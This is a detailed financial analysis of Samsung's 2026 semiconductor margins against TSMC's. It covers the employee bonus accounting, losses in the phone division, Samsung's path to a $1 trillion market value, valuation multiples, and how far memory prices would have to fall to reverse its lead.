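- The division has to earn more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028, and more than 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035. Otherwise Samsung pays no special bonus for that year.
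- Samsung pays in its own shares, after deducting tax. Employees can sell a third of them at once, a third after one year and the rest after two, and anyone who resigns has to give back the shares they can't yet sell.

The division had earned 249.4 trillion won by the end of September 2026, so only a very large loss in the fourth quarter could cancel the first payment, due in spring 2027. The union estimated that a memory employee with a salary of just over 80 million won would receive about 750 million won before tax (roughly $510,000), including the old bonus. A colleague in System LSI or Foundry would receive about 240 million won.

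Samsung has to record the bonus as a cost, called a provision, when employees earn it, months before it hands over any shares. Samsung mentioned incentive-related provisions in its second-quarter results without giving an amount. *Quarterly Operating Profit of 106 Trillion Won Excluding Performance Bonuses* (Song and Kim, 2026) reported an industry estimate of about 17 trillion won, with 11 trillion for the second quarter and 6 trillion for the first, when negotiations were still going on. The settlement's terms give nearly the same result, since 10.5% of each quarter's profit before bonuses is 5.6 trillion won for the first quarter and about 11.2 trillion for the second.

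For the third quarter, 송 and 곽 (2026), in *‘메이드 인 삼성’ 빅테크 첫 영업익 107조*, estimated bonuses at about 15 trillion won. That looks high for the special bonus alone, since the same calculation gives about 12.5 trillion. The estimate may include ordinary bonuses, or it may be wrong, as it came out almost three weeks before Samsung published its divisional profits.

### Chip margins with and without the bonus

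| DS operating margin, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 65.7% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| Without the special bonus | 65.7% | 83.3% | 81% to 83% |
| With each quarter's own bonus | 58.4% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| TSMC, for comparison | 58.1% | 60.3% | 58.7% |

Leaving out the bonus makes sense if the aim is to measure how much money memory chips were making before Samsung divided it between staff and shareholders. It also makes the later quarters comparable with the first, which had no such cost.

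A comparison with TSMC should deduct the bonus from Samsung's operating profit, because TSMC's operating profit is also calculated after paying its staff. The bonus is a cost even when paid in shares, because Samsung could have sold or canceled those shares. Only the 6 trillion won carried over from the first quarter is a one-off expense. Financial News applied that term to the whole provision, but the scheme can run until 2035.

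The fairest treatment is to move that 6 trillion won back to the quarter in which employees earned it. This lowers the first-quarter margin to 58.4%, or to 58.8% using 5.6 trillion won, compared with TSMC's 58.1%. Either lead is smaller than the roughly two points that came from the DS division's lower depreciation charge relative to revenue. Samsung was still far ahead on revenue and profit that quarter, but most of its margin lead existed because the settlement came in May rather than March. There is no sign that Samsung did anything irregular, since it hadn't yet agreed to pay when the quarter ended.

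The same adjustment widens Samsung's second-quarter lead to 14.4 points. The reported margin rose from 70.0% to 72.4% in the third quarter, but the adjusted margin fell from 74.7%, mostly because the won strengthened. *삼성전자, 애플·엔비디아도 못 넘은 '영업익 100조 벽' 깼다* puts the currency effect on the whole company's operating profit at about 10 trillion won. Adding all of that back to the DS division's revenue and profit would give a margin of 74.2%.

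Totals for the nine months to September avoid the timing problem, because by then the accounts included the bonuses for all three quarters. The DS division earned 249.4 trillion won on revenue of 356.3 trillion, a margin of 70.0%, compared with TSMC's 59.0% over the same period. This 11-point lead is much better evidence than the first quarter's 7.6-point lead, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of the bonus.

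### What dear memory did to Samsung's phones

The phone and network business lost 0.7 trillion won in the second quarter, its first quarterly loss, which The Business Times attributed to surging chip prices. Televisions and appliances also made a small loss, bringing the whole DX division's loss to about 0.8 trillion won. The division lost another 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter. It had made a profit of 3.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025, according to 조's *삼성전자 역대급 실적에도…폰·가전은 2분기 연속 적자 전망*.

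Samsung's phones were still selling. Daishin Securities estimated third-quarter shipments at 62 million, about the same as a year earlier, and the DX division's revenue rose 8% from the previous quarter as new folding phones went on sale. The division's problem was the cost of parts. In the first half of 2026, it paid about 211% more for mobile memory than its 2025 average. It was reluctant to pass the full increase on to customers because Chinese phone makers were competing hard for them. 조 describes a plan to protect market share and recover the profit once memory becomes cheaper.

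The third-quarter loss was smaller than the 1.8 trillion to 2.6 trillion won that brokers had forecast. Sales of more expensive phones helped, but on the October earnings call a Samsung phone executive said that profit would inevitably fall in the fourth quarter (이, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*). Memory for phones had been scarce since late 2025.

A small part of the chip division's profit therefore came at the expense of another part of Samsung. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the DX division's result worsened by 4.3 trillion won, while the DS division's profit grew by 99.5 trillion. The 4.3 trillion probably understates the effect on DX, since DX offset some of the extra cost with higher prices and savings elsewhere. Subtracting even several times that amount from the DS division's profit would still leave it far above TSMC's.

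The special bonus covers only chip workers, and Song reports that DX employees received 6 million won each in Samsung shares. On 16 July, between 5,000 and 7,000 DX employees gathered in Suwon, dressed in black, to protest against the difference in bonuses.

### Samsung as a whole still has a lower margin

Samsung as a whole, including phones and televisions, had an operating margin of 42.8% in the first quarter, 52.2% in the second and 55.0% in the third. TSMC's margin was higher each quarter, but its lead shrank from 15.3 percentage points to 8.1 and then 3.7. In each quarter, only Samsung's chip division beat TSMC on all three measures.

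Before bonuses, Samsung Electronics' company-wide margin would have been about 62% in the second quarter and 61% to 63% in the third, ahead of TSMC's. That comparison excludes bonuses from Samsung's costs but not from TSMC's, so it isn't a good reason to say that Samsung Electronics as a whole has overtaken TSMC.

TSMC's margin advantage is bigger for net profit, which is what remains after interest, tax and financial gains or losses. Samsung's third-quarter net profit was 75.1 trillion won, or 38.5% of revenue, compared with 51.1% at TSMC. Samsung's financial result reportedly swung from a gain of 4.7 trillion won in the second quarter to a loss of 9.5 trillion in the third, so its net profit rose only 5% while its operating profit rose 20%. In absolute terms, Samsung's net profit was still about twice TSMC's.

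Accounting for spending on factories and equipment, however, favors Samsung. Its capital expenditure was 56.9 trillion won in the first nine months, according to *Samsung hits record revenue as AI fuels chip profits* (Moyo, 2026). That was about 11% of the company's revenue. TSMC spent $40.64 billion, about 33% of its revenue. Operating profit counts this money only gradually, as depreciation, so Samsung's lead in cash left over after investment was probably larger than its lead in operating profit. Samsung was catching up on spending, though, and about half of its nine-month total came in the third quarter.

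### SK hynix and Micron

SK hynix almost made the same leap as Samsung in the first quarter. The table gives amounts in trillions of won.

| First quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's DS division | 81.7 | 53.7 | 65.7% |
| SK hynix | 52.6 | 37.6 | 71.5% |
| TSMC | 52.6 | 30.5 | 58.1% |

SK hynix beat TSMC on profit and margin and was level with it on revenue. At a slightly different exchange rate, SK hynix would have led on all three measures in the same quarter as Samsung.

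SK hynix's margin was also more convincing than Samsung's, because its uncapped bonus scheme was already in place and its 71.5% presumably included the cost. Including Samsung's own bonus in its first-quarter margin widens the gap between the two memory makers from about 6 points to 13. Losses at Foundry and System LSI explain part of the gap, but they can't explain most of it because memory is such a large share of Samsung's chip division.

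Micron was more profitable still, with an operating margin of 81% in the latest quarter it had published by early July, according to Song and Kim. Micron's fiscal quarters don't match Samsung's, so the comparison is approximate, but 81% is well above the DS division's second-quarter margin of 70.0%, or 74.7% counting only that quarter's bonus. Counterpoint expected margins at Samsung's DS division, SK hynix and Micron to average 75% to 80%.

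The evidence for the third quarter is weaker. Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026) includes a social media post saying that margins had continued to climb at all three companies and that Samsung's was still the lowest. The text of the post has no figures. The post fits the earlier pattern but would be of little value as evidence on its own.

Samsung's own strengths can't explain why three memory makers with different products and customers all passed TSMC's margin during the same shortage. Samsung's lead in revenue was so large because it had a much larger share of the DRAM market than SK hynix or Micron, and the same rise in prices therefore brought it far more money.

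## Reading the $1 trillion market value

In mid-October 2026, investors valued Samsung at about half as much as TSMC, although Samsung was making nearly three times TSMC's operating profit. Samsung had also been worth far less than TSMC when its market value passed $1 trillion in May. The most likely reason is that investors expected memory profits to fall far below their 2026 level.

Market value is the share price times the number of shares. Samsung has common shares, which carry votes, and preferred shares, which generally don't. The $1 trillion figure includes only the common shares, at least in the reports that specify which shares were counted.

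### The rise on 6 May

The market value of Samsung's common shares reached 1,500 trillion won ($1.03 trillion) in early trading on 6 May, according to Kim and Jin's *Samsung Electronics' market cap surpasses $1 trln*. *‘27만전자’ 돌파…코스피 단숨에 7400 넘었다* (서울신문, 2026) reports that the share price was up 12% by 9:52 a.m. and at one point was up 16%, at about 270,000 won.

Kim and Jin attributed the jump to a rally in American AI shares the night before. Other reports pointed to Samsung's record chip profit and to news that Apple had discussed having Samsung make its processors. Foreign investors bought a net 3.1 trillion won of Korean shares that day. GDN Online reported that some of the money may have come through a new arrangement that let small American investors buy Korean shares directly.

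SK hynix, which had no part in the Apple talks, also rose by more than 10%. So most of Samsung's gain probably came from enthusiasm for memory and AI in general, with the Apple news adding a few percentage points at most.

News coverage called Samsung the second Asian company to reach a market value of $1 trillion, after TSMC. That is true only if Asia excludes the Middle East. The ranking in 경향신문's *‘26만원 돌파’ 삼성전자, ‘시총 1조달러 클럽’ 올랐다…TSMC 이어 아시아 2번째* put Samsung twelfth in the world. The Saudi oil company Aramco was eighth, at $1.79 trillion, and TSMC was worth $1.86 trillion.

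### Why the date depends on the shares counted

Samsung had about 5.85 billion common shares. At the exchange rate Kim and Jin used, 1,458.2 won to the dollar, those shares were worth $1 trillion at about 249,000 won each. Samsung had closed the previous trading day at 232,500 won and opened on 6 May at 254,000, so on this basis its market value passed $1 trillion when trading opened.

If preferred shares are counted, Samsung probably reached $1 trillion earlier. In June they added about 9% to the value of the common shares. With the same addition in May, Samsung would have needed a share price of only about 229,000 won, slightly less than its previous close. The result is close, because the won gained more than 1% against the dollar on 6 May, and at the earlier, weaker rate Samsung would have needed about 232,000 won.

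IBTimes UK's *Samsung Hits $1 Trillion Valuation* cites a CNBC report that Samsung had already briefly reached $1 trillion on 26 February. The article doesn't specify which shares CNBC counted. Including the preferred shares might explain the earlier date, but that is a guess.

The exchange rate matters as much as the preferred shares. At the early July rate of about 1,530 won to the dollar, the common shares would have been worth $1 trillion at a price of 262,000 won. At the 4 December rate of 1,322.7, a price of 226,000 won would have been enough.

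### Up to June, then down by half

The table counts only common shares. Most of the won values are the share price multiplied by 5.85 billion shares, and the dollar values use an exchange rate from around each date.

| 2026 | Share price, won | Value, trillion won | Value, US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May, early afternoon | 266,000 | 1,555 | $1.07 trillion |
| 19 June, peak | 374,500 | 2,189 | $1.42 trillion |
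| 22 June | About 353,500 | 2,067 | $1.34 trillion |
| 30 October | 225,000 | 1,315 | $0.99 trillion |
| 25 November | 170,700 | 998 | $0.76 trillion |
| 4 December | 188,800 | 1,104 | $0.83 trillion |

The peak is the least certain figure in the table. It comes from *Samsung Electronics Aktienanalyse* (2026), on the investor site AktienCheck, and may be an intraday price rather than a closing one.

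On 22 June, SK hynix closed at a market value of 2,080 trillion won, slightly more than Samsung's common shares. Samsung had held first place on that measure since November 2000 (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 보통주 시총 1위…우선주 포함하면 아직은 삼성전자*). With its preferred shares, Samsung was worth 2,246 trillion won and still led. The company publicly objected to the reports, arguing that market value should include both kinds of share (박, 2026, *우선주는 왜 빼나"···'SK하이닉스 시총 1위' 반박 나선 삼성전자*). That argument served Samsung's interests, but it is right if the aim is to value the whole company. By the same standard, Samsung probably passed $1 trillion before the celebrated date.

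The next day, SK hynix fell nearly 12.5% and Samsung fell 12.3%. Gordon (2026) reported in *SK Hynix briefly tops Samsung as Korea’s most valuable company* that this made Samsung the most valuable again. By those percentages, SK hynix's common shares would still have been worth about 8 trillion won more than Samsung's, so Samsung's lead may depend on rounding or on including preferred shares.

Funds that promise twice a share's daily return may have made these swings larger. A fund with $100 of investors' money needs $200 of exposure to the share. If the share rises 10%, the exposure grows to $220 and the investors' money to $120, so the fund has to buy another $20 of exposure to get back to double. If the share falls, the fund has to sell. Such funds tracking Samsung and SK hynix launched in South Korea earlier in the year, and on 22 June the country's financial regulator said he regretted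 allowing them.

Samsung's shares fell again in late July, in the week it reported record second-quarter profits. *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit* (Kim, 2026) reports that investors were worried about the memory makers' planned spending on new factories and about competition from China, where CXMT had just made a strong stock market debut. The Korean market was so unstable that its main index, the Kospi, then rose 17.9% on 31 July.

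The October fall also followed record results. Samsung's third-quarter profit came in slightly below forecasts on 29 October, and the shares lost about 4% that day and 3% the next. Investors worried more about whether Samsung's customers could keep paying for AI data centers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reported that its investment more than doubled to $51.4 billion in the quarter, leaving it with a cash shortfall of $9.1 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Record profits fail to shield Samsung, SK hynix stocks*.

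On 25 November, Samsung's shares fell another 9.9%, to their lowest close since 31 March. 세계일보's *삼전닉스 9∼11% 급락…삼전, 시총 1천조원 하회* put the market value of the common shares at 998 trillion won and the preferred shares at 108 trillion. The share price was only 2% higher than at the end of March, while Samsung's quarterly operating profit had nearly doubled between the first and third quarters.

The shares then recovered to about 201,000 won before falling 6% to close at 188,800 won on Friday 4 December. The Korea Times' *KOSPI's seven-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns* (2026) attributed the fall to a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's own target for the quarter. At that price, Samsung's common shares were worth about $834 billion. Including preferred shares, at the ratio of 25 November, the company was worth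 about 1,220 trillion won, or $925 billion, which was still below $1 trillion.

### Comparing market value with profit

On 15 October, TSMC was worth about $2 trillion, almost double Samsung's value, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026). One way to compare the companies is to divide each one's market value by its annual operating profit, estimated here as four times the latest quarter's.

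TSMC's third-quarter operating profit of $27.4 billion comes to about $110 billion a year, and its $2 trillion market value is 18 times that. Samsung's operating profit of 107.4 trillion won comes to 430 trillion won a year, or between $310 billion and $320 billion at October's exchange rates. Its market value of just over $1 trillion is a little more than 3 times that, or closer to 4 times with preferred shares included. This calculation uses Samsung's total profit because its shareholders own the phone business as well as the chip business.

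| 2026 | Samsung, market value | Samsung, multiple | TSMC, market value | TSMC, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | $1.07 trillion | 6.8 | $1.86 trillion | 22 |
| Mid-October | Just over $1 trillion | 3 to 4 | About $2 trillion | 18 |
| 4 December | $0.83 trillion | 2.6 | $1.81 trillion | 16.5 |

The May row uses first-quarter profits, and the other two rows use third-quarter profits. TSMC's December value is based on its closing price of NT$2,260, reported in 聯合新聞網's *指數一路南下！台股收低1,079點跌破41K 台積電下挫55元收盤*, and converted at the mid-October exchange rate. Samsung's December multiple is 2.8 if its preferred shares are included.

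Both multiples fell, but Samsung's fell much further. Samsung's profit grew while its share price dropped, whereas TSMC's market value in dollars was nearly the same in December as in May.

A multiple of 3 could be a fair price for Samsung if investors expect its profit to fall, so it doesn't show that the shares are cheap. Suppose investors want a 10% annual return. A company that makes $100 a year forever and pays it all out is worth $1,000 to them, or 10 times its current profit. A company that makes $100 a year for two years and $20 a year after that is worth only about $340, or 3.4 times its current profit. To justify a multiple of 18, a company's profit would have to grow by about 4.4% a year indefinitely.

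The multiples show that investors have very different expectations for the two companies' future profits, or demand a much higher return from Samsung for the risk of owning its shares, but not whether those investors are right.

Using net profit instead of operating profit narrows the gap a little, with December multiples of about 4 for Samsung, including preferred shares, and 19 for TSMC. Neither version adjusts for the cash each company holds.

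### Why investors pay less for Samsung's profit

The best-supported explanation is that investors fear memory profits will fall. Samsung's shares dropped on news about future demand, supply and customers' finances in the same months that its profits broke records. Investors also had a recent reason to be wary, since the chip division had lost money in every quarter of 2023.

In late November, BNP Paribas predicted that memory supply would come close to matching demand from mid-2027 and cut its price target for Micron from $1,700 to $775, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi plunges back below 5,000 as chip sell-off returns*. Micron's shares fell 11% that day. Exame's *Bolha da IA?* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to fall in 2027 but DRAM to remain scarce.

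Samsung's share price on the day its market value passed $1 trillion doesn't strongly support the argument that AI has ended memory's cycle of boom and bust. Dave Mazza, who runs the American fund company Roundhill Investments, said that day that the milestone showed the market saw memory's role in AI as "structural, not cyclical". But Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung hits US$1tril valuation, joining TSMC in elite club* reported that Samsung was trading at 5.3 times its expected earnings for the following year, down from 14.4 times in October 2025. The share price had risen a lot, but expected earnings had risen much faster, and investors who believed those earnings would last should have paid more for them.

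By October, Samsung had better evidence that demand would last. It had signed long-term supply agreements with ten large customers and had already sold all the HBM it could make in 2027, but its shares still fell. The agreements help only if customers can pay, and the reports from Alphabet and OpenAI raised doubts about whether they could.

Applying TSMC's December multiple of 16.5 to Samsung gives a rough estimate of the fall in profit that its market value implies. At that multiple, a value of 1,220 trillion won corresponds to a profit of about 18.5 trillion won a quarter, a sixth of what Samsung earned in the third quarter and slightly less than it earned in the last quarter of 2025. This probably overstates the fall, because TSMC's multiple includes expected growth. At a multiple of 10, the one used in the example for a company with steady profits, the figure is about 31 trillion won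 a quarter, still less than a third of the latest profit.

TSMC's steadier earnings are the other part of the explanation. Its third-quarter net profit rose year on year for the eleventh quarter in a row, and its margin held at 52% in late 2022, when Samsung's nearly vanished. Customers have few alternatives, and TSMC reportedly plans to raise prices, according to finanzen.at's *Taiwan Semiconductor Has No Real Rival* (2026).

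TSMC is also vulnerable to a fall in AI spending. Its American-traded shares fell 23% from their high on 6 October to 2 December, based on prices in finanzen.ch's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Aktie News* (2026). The data center companies whose spending worries Samsung's shareholders also pay for most of TSMC's growth. Unlike TSMC, Samsung is also exposed to falling memory prices.

Losses outside Samsung's chip division explain very little. The other divisions together still made a small profit in the third quarter. Even if investors expected the phone and appliance division to keep losing 0.8 trillion won a quarter, and valued that loss at 18 times its annual total, it would reduce Samsung's value by only about 58 trillion won, or roughly 5%.

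SK hynix is a better comparison because it sells memory and has no phone business. At its 4 December close of 1.253 million won, it was worth about 890 trillion won, assuming its share count hadn't changed since June. That is 2.7 times its annualized third-quarter profit, almost exactly Samsung's multiple. Investors seem to be valuing Samsung as a memory maker and giving little weight to its other businesses.

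A comparison with SK hynix can't rule out a problem with Korean shares in general, since both companies are Korean. Investors have long paid less for Korean companies than for similar ones elsewhere, a gap known as the Korea discount. They often blame founding families, who control large groups while owning a small part of them, and boards that neglect small shareholders.

Poor governance could explain part of the valuation gap with TSMC, but probably not most of it. If it halved Samsung's value, removing the discount would raise the company's December multiple from 2.8 to 5.6, still only about a third of TSMC's. Samsung's multiple of expected earnings also fell from 14.4 in October 2025 to 5.3 in May 2026, even though its owners and managers stayed much the same. Comparing Samsung's multiple with Micron's would help separate the effect of being Korean from the effect of selling memory.

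### Samsung's payments to shareholders

Another common complaint about Korean companies is that they keep too much of their profit. In 2026, Samsung planned to return 90 to 110 trillion won to shareholders, or 7% to 9% of its market value (including preferred shares) on 4 December. TSMC's expected dividend for the year was $4.18 per American share, or about 1.1% of the share price.

Samsung had paid or committed about 35 trillion won to shareholders by late October, according to Qazinform's *Samsung's Q3 net profit surges sixfold on booming AI chip demand* (2026). That included a third-quarter dividend of 30 trillion won, or 4,601 won for each common and preferred share. The remaining 55 to 75 trillion won could come as dividends or through buying back and canceling shares, which would give each remaining share a slightly larger claim on future profits.

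The payments haven't raised Samsung's multiple so far. Its shares fell on 29 October, when it announced the third-quarter dividend and the estimate for the year. They rose 4.6% on 27 November, when it paid the dividend, but AktienCheck's *Samsung Aktie* (2026) linked that rise to possible government support for the stock market and relief from American chip tariffs.

Investors can reasonably treat most of the payouts as a one-time gain, because Samsung and SK hynix are funding them from boom profits. A yield of 7% to 9% would soon shrink if those profits fell. SK hynix announced more than 100 trillion won of shareholder returns for 2026 and still traded at about the same multiple as Samsung.

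## Estimating what would reverse the lead

If nothing else changed, memory prices would have to fall about 35% from their third-quarter level for Samsung's chip division to lose its lead over TSMC in operating margin. A fall of about 48% would erase the lead in operating profit, and about 57% would erase the lead in revenue. TrendForce doesn't expect DRAM prices to start falling before the last quarter of 2027, but TSMC is growing fast enough to lower some of these thresholds.

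### The break-even calculation

In the third quarter of 2026, the DS division had revenue of 147.1 trillion won and an operating profit of 106.5 trillion, so its costs were 40.6 trillion. Memory brought in 140.7 trillion won, about 96% of the revenue. The calculation assumes that the average price of memory falls and everything else stays the same, including the amount of memory sold, so profit falls by the same amount as revenue.

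Comparing TSMC's third-quarter results with Samsung's requires converting them to won. The Korea Times' *Stronger won fuels fears of earnings misses among Korean exporters* (2026) gives an average exchange rate of 1,502 won to the dollar for the second quarter and an average 84 won lower, or 1,418, for the third. At that rate, TSMC's revenue of $46.72 billion was worth 66.2 trillion won and its operating profit of $27.40 billion 38.9 trillion won.

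| Lead that Samsung would lose | DS revenue at that point, trillion won | Lost memory revenue, trillion won | Fall in memory prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 98.2 | 48.9 | 35% |
| Operating profit | 79.5 | 67.6 | 48% |
| Revenue | 66.2 | 80.9 | 57% |

TSMC's costs were 41.3% of its revenue. Samsung's costs of 40.6 trillion won would be the same share if its revenue were 98.2 trillion won. Samsung would need revenue of 79.5 trillion won to cover those costs and leave an operating profit of 38.9 trillion won.

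Even after a 57% fall, Samsung's average DRAM price would be about 40% above its level in the last quarter of 2025, because the third-quarter price was about 3.3 times that level. DRAM prices have fallen this far before. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip sold for $8.19 in 2018, at the peak of the boom before last, and for about $3.20 in early 2021, a drop of 61%.

### How the assumptions change the result

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

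| Assumption | Margin lead lost at | Profit lead lost at | Revenue lead lost at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only memory prices change | 35% | 48% | 57% |
| Special bonus stays at 10.5% of profit | 47% | 54% | 57% |
| No special bonus | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| Samsung sells 10% less memory | 28% | 42% | 53% |
| Samsung sells 10% more memory | 41% | 53% | 61% |
| Won at its 4 December rate | 30% | 46% | 57% |
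| TSMC meets its fourth-quarter forecast | 37% | 45% | 51% |

The bonus makes the biggest difference to the margin. It cost roughly 12.5 trillion won in the third quarter, and it would shrink as profit fell. If the division's annual profit fell below the scheme's minimum of 200 trillion won, Samsung wouldn't owe the bonus. That would happen if prices stayed 45% to 49% below their third-quarter level for a year, depending on whether Samsung measures the profit before or after the bonus. In a long downturn, the margin lead would therefore be in doubt at a price fall of about 47% and gone by 56%. The 35% figure better fits a sudden fall, before Samsung has adjusted its provisions.

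After a 35% fall, DRAM would still cost about 13% more than in the first quarter, when the division's margin was 65.7%. Samsung could lose its margin lead even at that higher price because its own costs have risen, almost entirely because of the special bonus. Its costs were 28.0 trillion won in the first quarter and would have been 28.1 trillion in the third without the bonus.

Selling less memory would bring all three thresholds closer. In the table, costs stay the same when sales change by 10%, which slightly exaggerates the effect because a factory that makes fewer chips uses fewer materials. Still, sales can easily drop along with prices, as they did in late 2018.

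In the row with a stronger won, all the division's costs are assumed to be in won. In practice, imported materials become cheaper when the won rises, as 권 (2026) pointed out in *1500원대→1370원…삼성·SK 실적에 '환율 역풍'*, so the true effect is smaller. The revenue threshold doesn't move, because the exchange rate changes both companies' revenue in won by the same proportion.

### Whether the leads would go in the same order as in 2019

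Samsung lost its margin lead at the start of 2019, its profit lead by 2020 and its revenue lead in 2022. The basic calculation gives the same order because Samsung's costs are higher than TSMC's. When two companies have the same margin, the one with higher costs has more revenue and more profit.

In the first quarter of 2019, Samsung's chip costs were about 10.4 trillion won and TSMC's about 5.7 trillion, so there was a wide gap between losing the first lead and the last. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung's costs were 40.6 trillion won and TSMC's were 27.4 trillion. Without the special bonus, Samsung's costs would have been almost the same as TSMC's, and when two companies have equal costs, they change places on all three measures at once. Samsung could therefore lose all three leads within a quarter or two if memory prices fell severely.

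The order in which TSMC regains its leads could also reverse. If TSMC meets the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast, its costs will be about 32 trillion won at the third-quarter exchange rate. With those costs, and if Samsung paid no special bonus, TSMC would regain the revenue lead first and the margin lead last.

### Price forecasts from November 2026

TrendForce published several forecasts in November. The DRAM figures through 2027 come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), and the NAND figures come from 聯合新聞網's *中系CSP下修訂單 2027年NAND Flash供需將反轉走跌*. The 2028 forecast comes from 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. All changes are from the previous quarter.

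| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | Up 10% to 15% | Up 8% to 13% |
| Q1 2027 | Up 5% to 10% | Down 0% to 5% |
| Q2 2027 | Up 3% to 8% | Down |
| Q3 2027 | Up 0% to 5% | Down |
| Q4 2027 | Up 0% to 5%, or down in the pessimistic case | Down |
| Q1 2028 | Down | No forecast |

Other forecasters were more cautious about the near term. Counterpoint expected smaller DRAM price increases than TrendForce through the first quarter of 2027, and expected prices to level off around the middle of that year. Kiwoom Securities expected DRAM prices to rise by only 3% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and NAND prices by 12%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung heads for 100 trillion won profit milestone in Q3*.

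If each DRAM price increase matched the midpoint of TrendForce's range, prices at the end of 2027 would be about a third higher than in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to fall by about half, rather than 35%, to reach the first threshold in the basic calculation. If they fell 15% a quarter, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would take until early 2029. TrendForce hasn't said how far it expects prices to fall in 2028.

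NAND prices are likely to fall first, but that alone couldn't reverse the lead. TrendForce estimated Samsung's third-quarter NAND revenue at $28 billion, or about 40 trillion won. If Samsung lost all of that revenue while costs stayed the same, the DS division would still have a margin of about 62%.

Some daily spot prices were already falling. TrendForce reported that NAND spot prices had dropped by more than 20%. The price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell about 7% in three weeks, to $43.32 by 24 November, while the price of newer DDR5 kept rising slightly, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026). The DDR4 price was still far above the $26 average that iNews24 gave for September, which was probably a contract price. If so, contract prices could keep rising for a while even as spot prices fell.

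### Why TrendForce and the memory makers disagree

TrendForce expects lower prices in 2028, mostly because of weaker demand. Chinese cloud companies have cut their memory orders for 2027, partly because they can't get enough AI processors. The US Commerce Department has tightened the rules on supplying computing power to Chinese companies. In the United States, companies in the supply chain expect tighter restrictions on data centers after the November midterm elections, and electricity is in short supply. Nvidia may also reduce its financing for neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power.

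These are threats to future projects rather than cancellations. The threatened American data centers are due in 2028 and are still at the planning or permit stage. American cloud companies recently raised their orders for 2027 because of projects already under construction, taking most of the DRAM that Chinese customers no longer wanted.

The memory makers expect the shortage to last longer. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September that the market would be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. *Trendforce*, an article published by the Swiss electronics retailer Digitec, gives some reasons for the difference: the makers spoke before the latest signs of weaker demand, they were talking about all memory, including HBM, and a company negotiating prices benefits when its customers fear a shortage. But the article also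 notes that falling contract prices from early 2028 are hard to reconcile with Mehrotra's forecast for that year.

On its October earnings call, Samsung forecast that supply would remain tight in 2028, based on the combined views of several market research firms. A month later, TrendForce, one of the best known of them, weakened the basis for that forecast by predicting that DRAM prices would fall across the board from the first quarter of 2028.

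The evidence for 2027 is much stronger. Even after reducing its forecasts, TrendForce expects industry DRAM revenue to grow 69% that year, to $1.15 trillion, and NAND revenue to grow 29%, to $419.3 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *中系 CSP 需求下修壓抑價格展望 2027年記憶體產值增速放緩*. Goldman Sachs cut its price targets for Samsung and SK hynix in late November but still thought 2027 might bring the tightest DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to a summary in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

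### HBM orders for 2027

Samsung sold its 2027 supply of HBM at what it called its target prices, and customers keep asking for more, 권 reported. KB Securities expects Samsung's HBM prices to more than double in 2027, and Hana Securities expects HBM to reach about 15% of the company's DRAM revenue, according to 세계일보's *‘풍향계’ 마이크론은 메모리 순풍 예고, 삼전닉스 영업익 180조 다가간다*. At third-quarter sales, 15% of DRAM revenue would be about 15 trillion won a quarter. Doubling the HBM price would add 15 trillion won, enough to offset a fall of about 12% in the price of Samsung's other memory.

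KB Securities also expects HBM to keep taking a larger share of the world's DRAM wafer capacity, reducing conventional DRAM's share from 73% in 2025 to 65% in 2026 and 59% in 2027. Total wafer capacity would have to grow by about 10% in 2027 just to keep conventional DRAM capacity from shrinking, although newer processes get more memory out of each wafer.

This squeeze could ease if HBM became less profitable than conventional DRAM. TrendForce put the 2027 price of HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, while DDR5's spot price in late November works out at about $3.80. HBM needs at least three times as much wafer per gigabit, so a maker selling DDR5 at that spot price would earn more per wafer than it would from HBM4. Large buyers usually pay contract prices, so the actual gap is probably smaller. But makers would have a reason to move some capacity back to conventional DRAM once their HBM commitments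 allowed it.

### How a price floor works

By late October, Samsung had signed long-term supply agreements with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. Carmakers and phone companies, as well as data center companies, were now asking for them, according to *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"* (권, 2026). Some existing customers had nearly finished negotiating extensions, and others wanted more memory than Samsung could promise.

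The target of covering 60% to 70% of capacity with contracts is for 2030, so they may not cover that much in 2028, when TrendForce expects prices to fall.

A contract can protect Samsung's sales volume, its price or both. Suppose a customer agrees to buy 1,000 chips a quarter at the market price, but never for less than $7 each. If the market price halves from $10 to $5, the customer still pays $7. A memory maker with 65% of its sales under such contracts would receive an average of $6.30, so its average price would fall by 37% instead of 50%.

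Floors like that would make Samsung's lead much safer. If floors 30% below the third-quarter price covered 65% of sales, the market price would have to fall 44% to erase the margin lead and 82% to erase the profit lead. No fall in price could erase the revenue lead, as long as customers kept buying the agreed amounts. But floors 50% below the third-quarter price would not protect the margin or profit lead in the basic calculation.

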